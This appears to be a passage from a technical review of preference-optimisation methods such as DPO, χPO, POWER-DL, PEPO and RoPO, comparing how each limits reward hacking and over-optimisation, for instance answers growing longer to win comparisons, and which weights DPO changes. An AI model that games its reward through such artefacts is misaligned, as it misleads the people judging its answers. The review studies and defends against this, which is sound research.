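The added ρ matters most for responses that become more likely. With β = 0.1, an increase of 1 in the implicit reward corresponds to a response becoming about 22,000 times as likely under DPO, but only about nine times as likely under χPO. An overestimated reward therefore does less damage under χPO. When a response becomes less likely, ρ is near zero and the two methods differ much less. A decrease of 1 in the implicit reward corresponds to the response becoming about 22,000 times less likely under DPO and 8,100 times less likely under χPO.

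The guarantee for χPO depends on a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover one good model π*:

C* = average over prompts of the sum over y of π*(y|x)² / π_data(y|x)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. If a good model always gives the same answer and 1% of the responses in the data are that answer, C* is 100. The guarantee needs more pairs when C* is larger.

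The guarantee also assumes that the responses in the pairs came from the reference model. Barla and colleagues point out that this is often false, since datasets such as UltraFeedback contain responses from many models, including proprietary ones. They simulated one prompt with three possible responses, the best of which made up 93% of the data. χPO did better than DPO when the reference model had the same distribution as the data. It failed when the reference model gave the best response a probability of 0.025% and a poor one nearly all the rest, because χPO treated the best response as unreliable even though the data covered it well.

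The same pattern appears in language models. In Rashidinejad and Tian's results, χPO's length-controlled win rate was 1 to 9 points lower than DPO's in all four settings with existing pairs. In the four settings with pairs sampled from the starting model, χPO did better than DPO in two, about the same in one and worse in one. These win rates do not measure hacking, but they suggest that the assumption about the source of the responses matters in practice.

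The supervised term also has a guarantee of this kind, which, according to Barla and colleagues, requires a convex set of permitted models and a known baseline model that the data cover well. They also note that both guarantees assume the set of models includes the best solution to the RLHF objective. This assumption is less plausible when only a few weights are trained, so combining χPO with such a restriction could lose the theoretical protection.

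### POWER-DL

POWER-DL combines a new loss, POWER, with labels that change during training. POWER starts from an objective in which an imaginary adversary picks the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons. The model must do well under that reward, so it gains little from responses that look good only because the data say little about them. The objective also replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, which favours spreading probability over several responses. If ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, the practical version of the loss is

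−log σ( β[ ℓ_w − ℓ_l + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| ] ) − ηβℓ_w

The last term is supervised training on the chosen response, with η setting its strength. No reference model appears in the loss.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove a bound on how far a model that solves the POWER objective can fall short of any model that the data cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the reward functions under consideration and lies between 0 and R, but not that the responses came from the reference model. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for large rewards.

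POWER protects against bad responses that look good by chance, but it still fails when a good response looks bad by chance. The changing labels address this second error. Each pair has a label l, which starts at 1. The loss for the pair is l times the POWER loss as labelled, plus 1 − l times the loss with the two responses swapped. After each step, l moves a little towards the model's current estimate s of the probability that the chosen response is better:

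l ← (1 − γ)l + γs

In the simplified analysis, the update from a pair is proportional to l − s, the difference between its label and the model's estimate, so it is zero when the two are equal. A common pair moves the model quickly, before its label has changed much, while a rare pair's label changes first and the model stays close to where it started. The total movement is at most proportional to the pair's share of the data divided by γ.

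It is less clear how this works in a language model, because nearly every pair in a preference dataset appears only once, so the counts do not distinguish trustworthy pairs from untrustworthy ones. A pair that resembles many others might still move quickly, since they all train the same weights, but the analysis does not establish this because it treats responses as separate.

POWER-DL's largest reported gains over DPO were 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, which also compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Both gains came from Llama 3 8B trained on the existing HelpSteer2 pairs. POWER-DL improved on DPO in all eight settings, by at least 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard, but the gains were usually about half as large as the maximums.

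Better handling of coverage may not explain all of the gain. SimPO, an earlier method, also uses average log-probability per token and no reference model, but has no guarantee against poor coverage. In the setting with the largest gain, it scored 25.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 18.5% for DPO and 31.5% for POWER-DL. About half of POWER-DL's advantage over DPO might therefore come from features it shares with SimPO. POWER without the changing labels reached 29.6% in that setting, so the labels added about two points. With the existing UltraFeedback pairs, POWER alone was about one point ahead of DPO, and the labels added another three.

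### PEPO

PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, treats disagreement between models as a sign of poor coverage. It splits the data into L parts and trains a separate model on each. The loss is −log σ( β(u_w − u_l) + λ ), where the small positive λ lowers the margin needed to explain a preference. To generate text, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, then rescales these values to sum to one.

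Suppose three models give token A probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, token B 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and token C 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Averaging gives A and B 0.4 each. Taking the minimum for each token gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. A low probability from one model is enough to make A unlikely. If one model has learned to favour a bad response because of an unlucky comparison, the others, which did not train on that comparison, will probably give the response a lower probability.

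The guarantee for PEPO makes no assumption about who wrote the responses, but it covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, with repeated comparisons divided evenly among the models. With one prompt, ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires L = 27 models, whereas the experiments used between 2 and 4. The theory also sets λ separately for each pair from the number of times it appears, but the experiments used a constant of 0.1. Changing this constant made little difference to the results, so the minimum probably accounts for most of PEPO's effect.

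Barla and colleagues measured over-optimisation directly by following the win rate over several epochs of training on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose in the first few epochs and then dropped for every model they tried. PEPO's rose and then levelled off if L was large enough (3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2 for the two 7B models). Increasing L further made the 7B results worse, because each of the L models had less data.

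However, each PEPO model gets fewer updates per epoch than DPO does. With a batch size of 64, DPO makes about 950 updates per epoch. When L is 3, each PEPO model makes about 320, so it needs three epochs to make as many updates as DPO makes in one. PEPO could look more stable partly because its models have changed less from their starting point. The levelling off is evidence that this is not the whole explanation, since a model that was only slower should still have been improving. A plot against KL divergence would settle the question.

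With each method at its best epoch, PEPO also had a higher win rate than two other remedies, χPO and DPO with a supervised term. The rates were 76.1%, 70.7% and 69.7% respectively for Llama, and 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4% for Mistral. This is the only comparison here of PEPO with these methods, and PEPO's designers ran it with a single random seed. UltraFeedback also violates the assumption behind χPO's guarantee.

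The method is slow when the minimum is applied to whole responses, as the theory requires, because it generates each response and then rejects it if the models disagree too much. As training continued, almost every response was rejected, and evaluation took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version. Neither version produces a single set of weights, so developers can't easily continue with reinforcement learning afterwards.

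PEPO could train every weight in each model, but in these experiments it trained only rank-16 LoRA adapters, which have 0.5% to 1.5% as many parameters as the full model. The DPO baseline appears to have used the same adapters. If so, the drop in the baseline's win rate shows that DPO can over-optimise even when it trains so few parameters.

### Artefacts in the labels

None of these losses distinguishes a preference for a response's content from a preference for an artefact. When a reward model labels the pairs, developers can try to correct for artefacts in that model. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a "robust reward model" to ignore features that do not depend on the prompt, such as length and format.

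The method adds comparisons that include responses to other prompts. A response written for the prompt should beat one written for a different prompt, even if the other is longer or better formatted. If neither response was written for the prompt, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model that relies on length will get many of these comparisons wrong, so training pushes it to use the relation between prompt and response.

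With Gemma 2 9B as the base, the extra data raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15% on Reward-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Liu and colleagues then trained one DPO model using the ordinary reward model and another using the robust one. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.46% for the first and 52.49% for the second. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of ten, the first averaged 7.27 and the second 8.31.

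The gain in win rate is striking given that the reward model made only about 18% fewer errors on Reward-Bench. One explanation is that the remaining errors were less systematic. If a reward model's mistakes all favour the same artefact, DPO can amplify it, whereas scattered mistakes partly cancel out. The benchmark gains do not test this explanation directly. The length correction makes longer answers an unlikely cause of the gains, but it does not correct for format.

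The added comparisons also leave some artefacts in place. If both responses answer the prompt and raters preferred the longer one, the original label still rewards length. In its conclusion, *RRM* (2024) suggests matching artefacts within each pair as future work, which would address this more directly.

### Win rates and lost abilities

A remedy that prevents reward hacking should improve answers without damaging other abilities. The table gives results from Rashidinejad and Tian for Llama 3 8B trained on the existing HelpSteer2 pairs. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average of eight tests, including GSM8K.

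| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 32.5 | 53.7 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 11.0 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.8 | 56.5 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 41.7 | 55.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 23.4 | 54.0 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 36.5 | 56.3 |

SimPO's results most resemble typical reward hacking, since its win rate rose while its mathematics score fell by almost 14 points. POWER-DL had the highest win rate and roughly preserved its mathematics score. Adding the supervised term gives the most useful comparison with DPO, because the win rates are almost equal but the mathematics scores differ by nearly 10 points. This is some evidence that the term prevents damage without making the answers worse.

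Length-regularised DPO and χPO also did better in mathematics than the starting model, but their win rates were far below DPO's. These two methods may have changed the model less than DPO did. A higher β in ordinary DPO could have the same effect, but the comparison did not try values above 0.1. The researchers also chose each method's settings by how well the trained model ranked validation pairs, a measure that had little relation to answer quality in the Pythia experiments. Some methods might therefore have done better with other settings.

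DPO does not always lower mathematics scores. On the existing UltraFeedback pairs, it raised the GSM8K score from 47.3% to 52.8%. POWER-DL scored 54.4% there, but its results on all eight tests are identical to those of a rival method, and SimPO's results match DPO's on seven of the eight. At least some of these rows in the results table are probably copying errors. The largest gains in mathematics and truthfulness that the paper claims for POWER-DL come from its duplicated row, so the HelpSteer2 results are safer to rely on.

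If a model trained with restricted DPO kept its abilities but won fewer comparisons, the trial would face the same problem as those of χPO and length-regularised DPO. To show that the restriction itself helped, restricted DPO would have to beat ordinary DPO with a higher β at the same KL divergence. Preferably, it would also beat DPO with a supervised term, which is very easy to add.

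## Measurements of which weights DPO changes

Restricted training can separate the benefits of DPO from its faults only if the two depend, at least partly, on different weights. If the same weights make answers both more helpful and too long, freezing some of them will tend to weaken both effects. Several researchers have compared models before and after DPO to find which weights changed, but most of their measurements describe the change as a whole, not the part that causes a particular fault.

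### Sparse changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models with the checkpoints they started from. It covers ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, and reports that training with these algorithms changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. In Tulu 3, DPO changed 19% of the weights in the 8B model and 5% in the 70B model. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights in the models it checked.

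The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changing in nearly every weight matrix. Only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the signals between layers, hardly changed. This pattern therefore gives developers no obvious layers to freeze.

The percentages depend on what counts as a change. Developers usually release models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring BF16 values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.000008 near 0.001 to about 0.00006 near 0.01. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, so a weight near 0.001 could move to the next BF16 value and still count as unchanged. The table shows how the share of unchanged weights depends on this tolerance. KTO, like SimPO, is a relative of DPO.

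| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

With the stricter tolerance, the share of changed weights in Tulu 3 70B rises from 4.8% to 12.4%. In the SimPO model it rises from 11% to 41%, well above the range of 5% to 30%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also consider a fixed tolerance unreliable, and count a weight as changed whenever its BF16 value differs after training.

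### Rounding and the learning rate

Even an exact comparison of BF16 values misses small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each step typically moves a weight by about the learning rate or less. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before it rounds to a different BF16 value, while a weight of 0.001 needs about eight. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit (FP32) copy of the weights, which accumulates small changes, but the released BF16 model shows a change only if the total is large enough to alter the rounded value.

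Two studies of reinforcement learning measured this effect directly. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. They identify the learning rate as the main factor. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a 30B model, more than 99.4% of the FP32 weights changed between updates, but fewer than 1% of the BF16 weights did. These percentages cover short intervals, so they are not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' totals for whole training runs.

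The most direct evidence about DPO comes from *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026). DPO changed at least 99.99% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B when the model was trained with its weights in FP32. In an earlier round of fine-tuning runs that kept the weights in BF16, 77% to 98% never changed. The model is small, but the FP32 result shows that DPO does not always leave most weights unchanged.

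Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute sparsity mainly to training on responses to which the model already assigns high probability. When a model had no prior fine-tuning on similar data, DPO left only about 7% of its weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected responses left 91% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference to sparsity. The two explanations are compatible, since high-probability responses may produce smaller or less consistent updates, which are more likely to be lost to rounding.

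Zhu and colleagues accept that BF16 rounding makes updates look sparser than they are. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding alone can't explain which weights change, because their training software accumulates updates in FP32. They say the structure of the pretrained model steers updates towards particular weights.

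Five reinforcement learning runs started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, for pairs of runs, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Changes were less common in "principal weights", which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix, and more common in weights close to zero.

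Rounding could produce part of this pattern, because a small weight needs fewer steps to reach a new BF16 value. To test their account, Zhu and colleagues rearranged some layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those in an unmodified run no more than expected by chance. But the rearrangement also changed which positions held small weights, so the test does not rule out rounding as the cause. In the one DPO model they analysed, a version of Llama 3 8B, the changes also avoided principal weights.

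### Overlap between training runs

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO several times to test whether DPO changes a distinct set of weights for each thing it teaches. If it did, runs on different data should have few changed weights in common. Two runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

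The next run used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems instead of general preference data. It changed only 14.6% of the weights, and 67% of these had also changed in the run on general data, again compared with 37% expected by chance. In a different model, 59% of the weights that DPO changed had also changed under PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method, compared with 23% expected by chance.

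Mukherjee and colleagues see this overlap as a sign that developers could reuse a subnetwork from one run in another. But it may also make it harder to separate good changes from bad ones. If training on mathematics and training on general conversation change many of the same weights, which weights change may depend more on the starting model than on what the model learns. Weight size could explain some of the overlap, since the same weights are small at the start of every run.

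### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights matter. They first trained Tulu 3 8B with ordinary DPO and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed in the first run.

The second model did at least as well as the first on all five benchmarks, averaging 41.9% compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose most on one set of questions from the US law school admission test, from 21.3% to 24.8%. A difference of 1.6 points between the averages of two runs could be noise, so the result is better evidence that the restriction did no harm than that it helped. An experiment with PRIME gave a similar result.

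The two DPO models also had similar weights, with 94.0% equal within the usual tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Much of this agreement was inevitable, because the weights outside the subnetwork stayed at their starting values in the second run and barely moved in the first. If those weights made up about 81% of the total, as in the released Tulu 3 8B, only about two-thirds of the weights inside the subnetwork matched.

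At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched their starting values. This is a loose test because a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction at the peak learning rate to move that far, so many weights would still match after training.

If training only the subnetwork reproduces the ordinary DPO model, it should also reproduce that model's reward hacking. This is an inference, because the benchmarks tested reasoning and knowledge rather than the length or quality of free-form answers. The training loss supports the inference, since it was consistently lower when only the subnetwork was trainable. The restriction therefore did not make the DPO objective harder to satisfy, including through reward hacking.

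The method chooses weights by how far they moved, whether or not the change improved the answers, and it requires a full DPO run to find them. The experiment trained all the weights that ordinary DPO changes, whereas a restriction that reduced reward hacking would have to leave some of them out.

### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

LoRA cannot reproduce every sparse update. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its weights, but the update can have the full rank of 4,096. Rank-16 LoRA can alter all 16.8 million weights, but its update has a rank of at most 16.

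DPO's updates to Tulu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A mask that selects individual weights could allow such an update, but LoRA could only approximate it because LoRA's updates are low-rank. Evidence that DPO works when it trains only a sparse subnetwork therefore does not show that it works with LoRA.

Rank can also be misleading, because it counts weak directions as much as strong ones. Altaf points out that random noise has nearly full rank too, and recommends comparing updates with noise on several measures. One is stable rank, which uses the singular values of the update, a measure of the strength of each direction:

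stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, its rank is 100, but its stable rank is 199/100, or about 2.

DPO changed the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B in many directions, but a few were much stronger than the rest. The update's stable rank was only 5.3% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. Yet 96.6% of its singular values were at least 1% as large as the largest one, close to the 99.6% for noise. The weaker directions also accounted for much of the update, since it took more than half of all the directions to make up 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. LoRA could therefore capture the strongest directions but would leave out most of the others. These measurements don't show whether the others affect the model's answers.

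Altaf then tested whether the strong directions were related to preferences. Altaf trained a control model on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the ordinary DPO model favoured the chosen response 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is about chance.

The updates from ordinary DPO and the control were nearly the same size and shape. For each matrix, Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions in each update, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and unrelated sets score about 0.03. Ordinary DPO scored 0.27 against the control and 0.28 against another ordinary run with a different seed and data sample. Learning the preferences therefore had almost no detectable effect on the strongest directions.

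This result weakens the case for using the largest weight changes to find what a model learned from DPO. If the preferences are hard to find this way, an artefact such as length is likely to be harder. However, the evidence comes from one small model that learned its preferences only moderately well, and half the control's pairs kept their original labels. The preferences could also depend on weaker directions that the comparison left out.

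The number of changed weights and the rank of an update do not indicate whether DPO disturbs the angles between neurons, the damage that Yang, Jia and colleagues designed their rotation method to prevent.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

Two studies looked at how DPO changes a language model's production of toxic text. They concentrated on the blocks of neurons in every layer of the model. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the model's hidden vector by adding its own "value vector" to the hidden vector, which makes some tokens more likely.

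In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic value vectors were almost the same after DPO. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This threshold alone is weak evidence of a small change, because an update 10% as large as the original weights and at right angles to them would still leave a similarity of 0.995. But Lee and colleagues also found that the average size of the differences was below 10⁻⁵.

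DPO left the toxic vectors in place but made the model use them less. Small changes across many earlier neurons together shifted the hidden vector, so the toxic neurons responded less strongly. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text. When they made just seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO.

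*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the drop in toxicity came from the toxic neurons. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, the researchers set the activations of selected neurons (how strongly they respond) to their average values after DPO. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores. "Helpful neurons" are those whose change during DPO pushed the hidden vector away from toxicity. They make up slightly more than half of all neurons in each model.

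| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All helpful neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Changing the 256 most toxic neurons produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The effect was largest in GPT-2, the model in the earlier study. Changing all the helpful neurons reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO in the other two models. This was possible because it left the remaining neurons unchanged, whereas DPO had changed them in ways that pushed towards toxicity.

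These results suggest that freezing most neurons could block much of what DPO normally does, but they don't prove that many weights have to change. The experiment measured activations, and changing a few weights in an early layer can shift the activations of many later neurons. DPO might also reduce toxicity in another way if most neurons were frozen. Lee and colleagues ask what would happen if developers updated only the weights that produce toxic text, but leave the question for future work. This restriction might make DPO change the toxic vectors instead of bypassing them.

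### Locating an artefact such as length

Both studies trained models to reduce toxicity, so they show where an intended change occurred rather than where an exploit did. Neither looked for weights that make answers longer, and both measured activations over only 20 generated tokens, which is too few to study answer length. The studies of sparsity and rank also did not try to locate the weights responsible for length or any other artefact.

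To look for the weights that make answers longer, researchers could train two models from the same checkpoint, one on ordinary preference pairs and the other on pairs whose chosen and rejected responses have equal lengths. They could then restore selected weights in the first model to their starting values and test whether its answers became shorter without becoming worse. They would need to repeat the experiment with several seeds, because Altaf's results show how much two updates can differ even when both models are trained on the same kind of data. Gradient routing avoids this search because researchers choose before training which weights should learn the unwanted behaviour.

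## Trials of DPO with restricted parameter updates

The effect of restricted training on reward hacking depends on which weights stay trainable, as a model with only two of them shows.

### A model with two trainable weights

Near the start of training, small changes to the weights alter the implicit reward margin almost linearly. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this approximation to write the margin on pair i as

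m_i ≈ Φ_i · Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and Φ_i lists how much a change in each weight would raise the margin. DPO then becomes logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features.

Suppose that one weight, a, makes answers better and another, b, makes them longer. In every training pair, one response is better and one is longer. Let q be 1 if raters chose the better response and −1 if they chose the worse one, and let ℓ be 1 or −1 in the same way for length. The margin is then

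m = aq + bℓ

Out of 100 pairs, the chosen response is better and longer in 56, better but shorter in 24, worse but longer in 14, and worse and shorter in 6. Raters therefore chose the better response 80% of the time and the longer one 70% of the time. The table shows the values of a and b that minimise the DPO loss, which starts at 0.693.

| What training may change | a (quality) | b (length) | Loss |
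|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.447 |
| Quality weight only | 1.39 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Length weight only | 0 | 0.85 | 0.611 |
| Both, with a total movement of at most 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.574 |
| A single weight that raises a and b equally | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.461 |

Freezing the length weight removes the exploit and keeps the gain in quality. Freezing the quality weight instead leaves only the exploit, but the loss still falls, so the training curve would look normal.

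If total movement is limited to 0.5, all of it goes to quality, because quality predicts the raters' choices better than length does. If raters had chosen the longer response 80% of the time and the better one 70%, all the movement would go to length instead, as the capacity hypothesis predicts when an artefact is the easiest thing to learn. The form of the limit matters too. If a² + b² is limited to 0.25, training moves a to about 0.43 and b to about 0.26. Their ratio is almost the same as in ordinary training, so this restriction weakens the exploit and the benefit by similar proportions, much as stopping early would.

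The model in the last row is closer to a real network, where one weight usually affects several things. It can't improve quality without also writing more, and it ends up with a stronger bias towards length than ordinary training produces. Its loss is still lower than that of the model with only the quality weight trained, so a developer who compared the two restrictions by loss would pick the worse one.

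How far a weight moves in training also depends on how strongly it affects the margin. Sasaki and Sato show that if some setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly, the direction of the weights after long training approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Suppose every chosen response is both better and longer, but a change in the length weight b raises the margin twice as much as an equal change in the quality weight a. The length weight then moves twice as far, although both features predict the labels perfectly.

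Sasaki and Sato also offer some evidence that DPO can teach two things through mostly separate changes. They trained GPT-2 models on the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's dataset, and found 11 to 35 times less interference between the two updates with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. But the two halves contain different pairs, whereas quality and length vary within the same pairs, so each gradient step can teach both.

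### RoPO and the angles between neurons

The most direct trial of restricted training as a remedy for reward hacking in DPO is Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization (RoPO), from Yang and colleagues. They claim that DPO makes a model's neurons collapse towards similar directions, which makes them redundant and damages what the model has learned. To measure this, they use hyperspherical energy:

HE(W) = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of 1 / ‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖

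Here ŵ_i is neuron i's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Two neurons at right angles are √2 apart, so their term is 0.71. If the angle is only 10 degrees, the term is 5.7. The energy is therefore high when many neurons point in nearly the same direction.

Yang and colleagues measured the energy of the query and value matrices in the first two layers. These matrices belong to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the energy, while DPO raised it, and by more when β was smaller.

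RoPO prevents any such rise. It first splits each neuron into a magnitude and a direction and freezes the directions. It then multiplies all the directions in a matrix by one rotation R, so that

W′ = m · ( R · W/‖W‖ )

where m holds the magnitudes. Training adjusts only R and m. The rotation leaves the angles between neurons unchanged, so the energy stays the same too. After training, developers can fold the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

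R combines a series of small rotations, each turning one pair of neighbouring coordinates, with two reflections that act on all the coordinates at once. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, R and m together have 16,383 trainable parameters, about half as many as rank-4 LoRA. Yang and colleagues apply RoPO only to the query and value matrices, so it trains about 0.015% as many parameters as full DPO.

The RoPO paper also claims that the small rotations can together produce any rotation. This cannot be true, because a general rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent angles and RoPO's small rotations have only 4,095 in total. RoPO therefore restricts where the model changes (two matrices per layer), what kind of change it makes (one that preserves angles) and how many such changes are available. Any of these three restrictions could explain a good result.

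### Win rates and answer length

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions, trained it on UltraFeedback with each method, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2. The LoRA and DoRA runs used rank 4. DoRA, like RoPO, separates magnitudes from directions, but it updates the directions with a low-rank matrix, so the angles between neurons can change.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
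|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.5% | 790 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.7% | 1,347 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 8.1% | 1,194 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2% | 962 |
| DPO with DoRA | 10.0% | 967 |
| SamPO | 11.2% | 1,156 |
| LD-DPO | 10.8% | 979 |
| RoPO | 11.4% | 1,042 |

LoRA kept about half of DPO's gain in win rate and added less than a third as much length. This was a better trade-off than raising β to 0.3, which kept 78% of the gain and 73% of the added length. LoRA was still a poor remedy, because it lost more comparisons than DPO after the correction for length. DoRA did better, matching DPO's win rate with answers almost as short as LoRA's.

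RoPO had the highest win rate in the table, but its lead over SamPO and LD-DPO is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

RoPO's lead looks larger on the other two benchmarks because of how Yang and colleagues scored them. They multiplied each win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the model's, so a model that wins equally often with answers half as long scores twice as high. On MT-Bench, RoPO scored 24.0 and DPO 14.8, with average lengths of 970 and 1,591. If the researchers used average lengths, multiplying each score by its length undoes the weighting, and the raw win rates differ by only about 1%. RoPO therefore improved on DPO by winning about as often with much shorter answers.

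The results for Llama 2 13B differ. RoPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were only 3% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate was 8.9% against 8.0%. On MT-Bench, RoPO scored 22.4 and DPO scored 15.0 with answers of nearly equal length, so the weighting does not explain the gap. However, MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so each accounts for 1.25 points of raw win rate.

The improvement claimed for RoPO differs between versions of the abstract by Yang and colleagues. In the conference proceedings record and the preprint listing, RoPO gains up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and beats the best rival by 6.2 to 7.5 points on MT-Bench. In the abstract printed with the full text, these figures are 0.5 points and 1.9 to 4.0 points. The paper's results table supports the smaller figures.

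### Forgetting and variety

Yang and colleagues also count forgotten knowledge as a sign of reward hacking. To test for it, they trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of commonsense questions, then fine-tuned it on general instructions and applied each preference method. Before the instruction training, the model answered 85.0% of the commonsense questions correctly.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Commonsense questions |
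|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% |
| DPO with LoRA | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| LD-DPO | 12.9% | 80.6% |
| SimPO | 12.7% | 70.5% |
| RoPO | 13.7% | 85.4% |

RoPO did best on both measures, and LoRA prevented the small loss that ordinary DPO caused. IPO also prevented this loss while training every weight, but its win rate was low. LD-DPO controlled length well in the earlier experiment but caused more forgetting than DPO in this one, so passing a test for one fault does not mean a model will pass a test for another.

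The larger drops probably occurred in part because models stopped answering in the form the test expects, not only because they lost knowledge. SimPO scored 33.6% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about half right. Yang and colleagues read some of the failed answers and found models that repeated the text of an option instead of naming it, or replied that they didn't know.

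A further experiment used preference pairs about mathematics. DPO and RoPO both raised Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K from 75.1% to 77.3%, and LoRA raised it to 76.8%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, DPO lowered the score from 58.9% to 57.2%, LoRA to 58.2% and RoPO to 58.7%. The restrictions again preserved slightly more of the original score, though ordinary DPO lowered it by only 1.7 points.

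RoPO's answers were also more varied than those of most other methods, as measured by the share of words and short phrases that do not repeat. That share tends to fall as texts get longer, so some of RoPO's advantage may come from its answers being shorter. Human annotators, who can allow for length, also tended to prefer RoPO's answers in a comparison on Llama 3 8B.

### Whether preserving the angles explains the result

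The evidence linking neuron collapse to over-optimisation is correlational. Lowering β raised the energy and also makes over-optimisation worse, but it lets the whole model change more, which would alter many other properties of the weights. The energy was also measured in only two layers. RoPO keeps the energy constant by design, so measuring it under RoPO can't show whether collapse causes over-optimisation.

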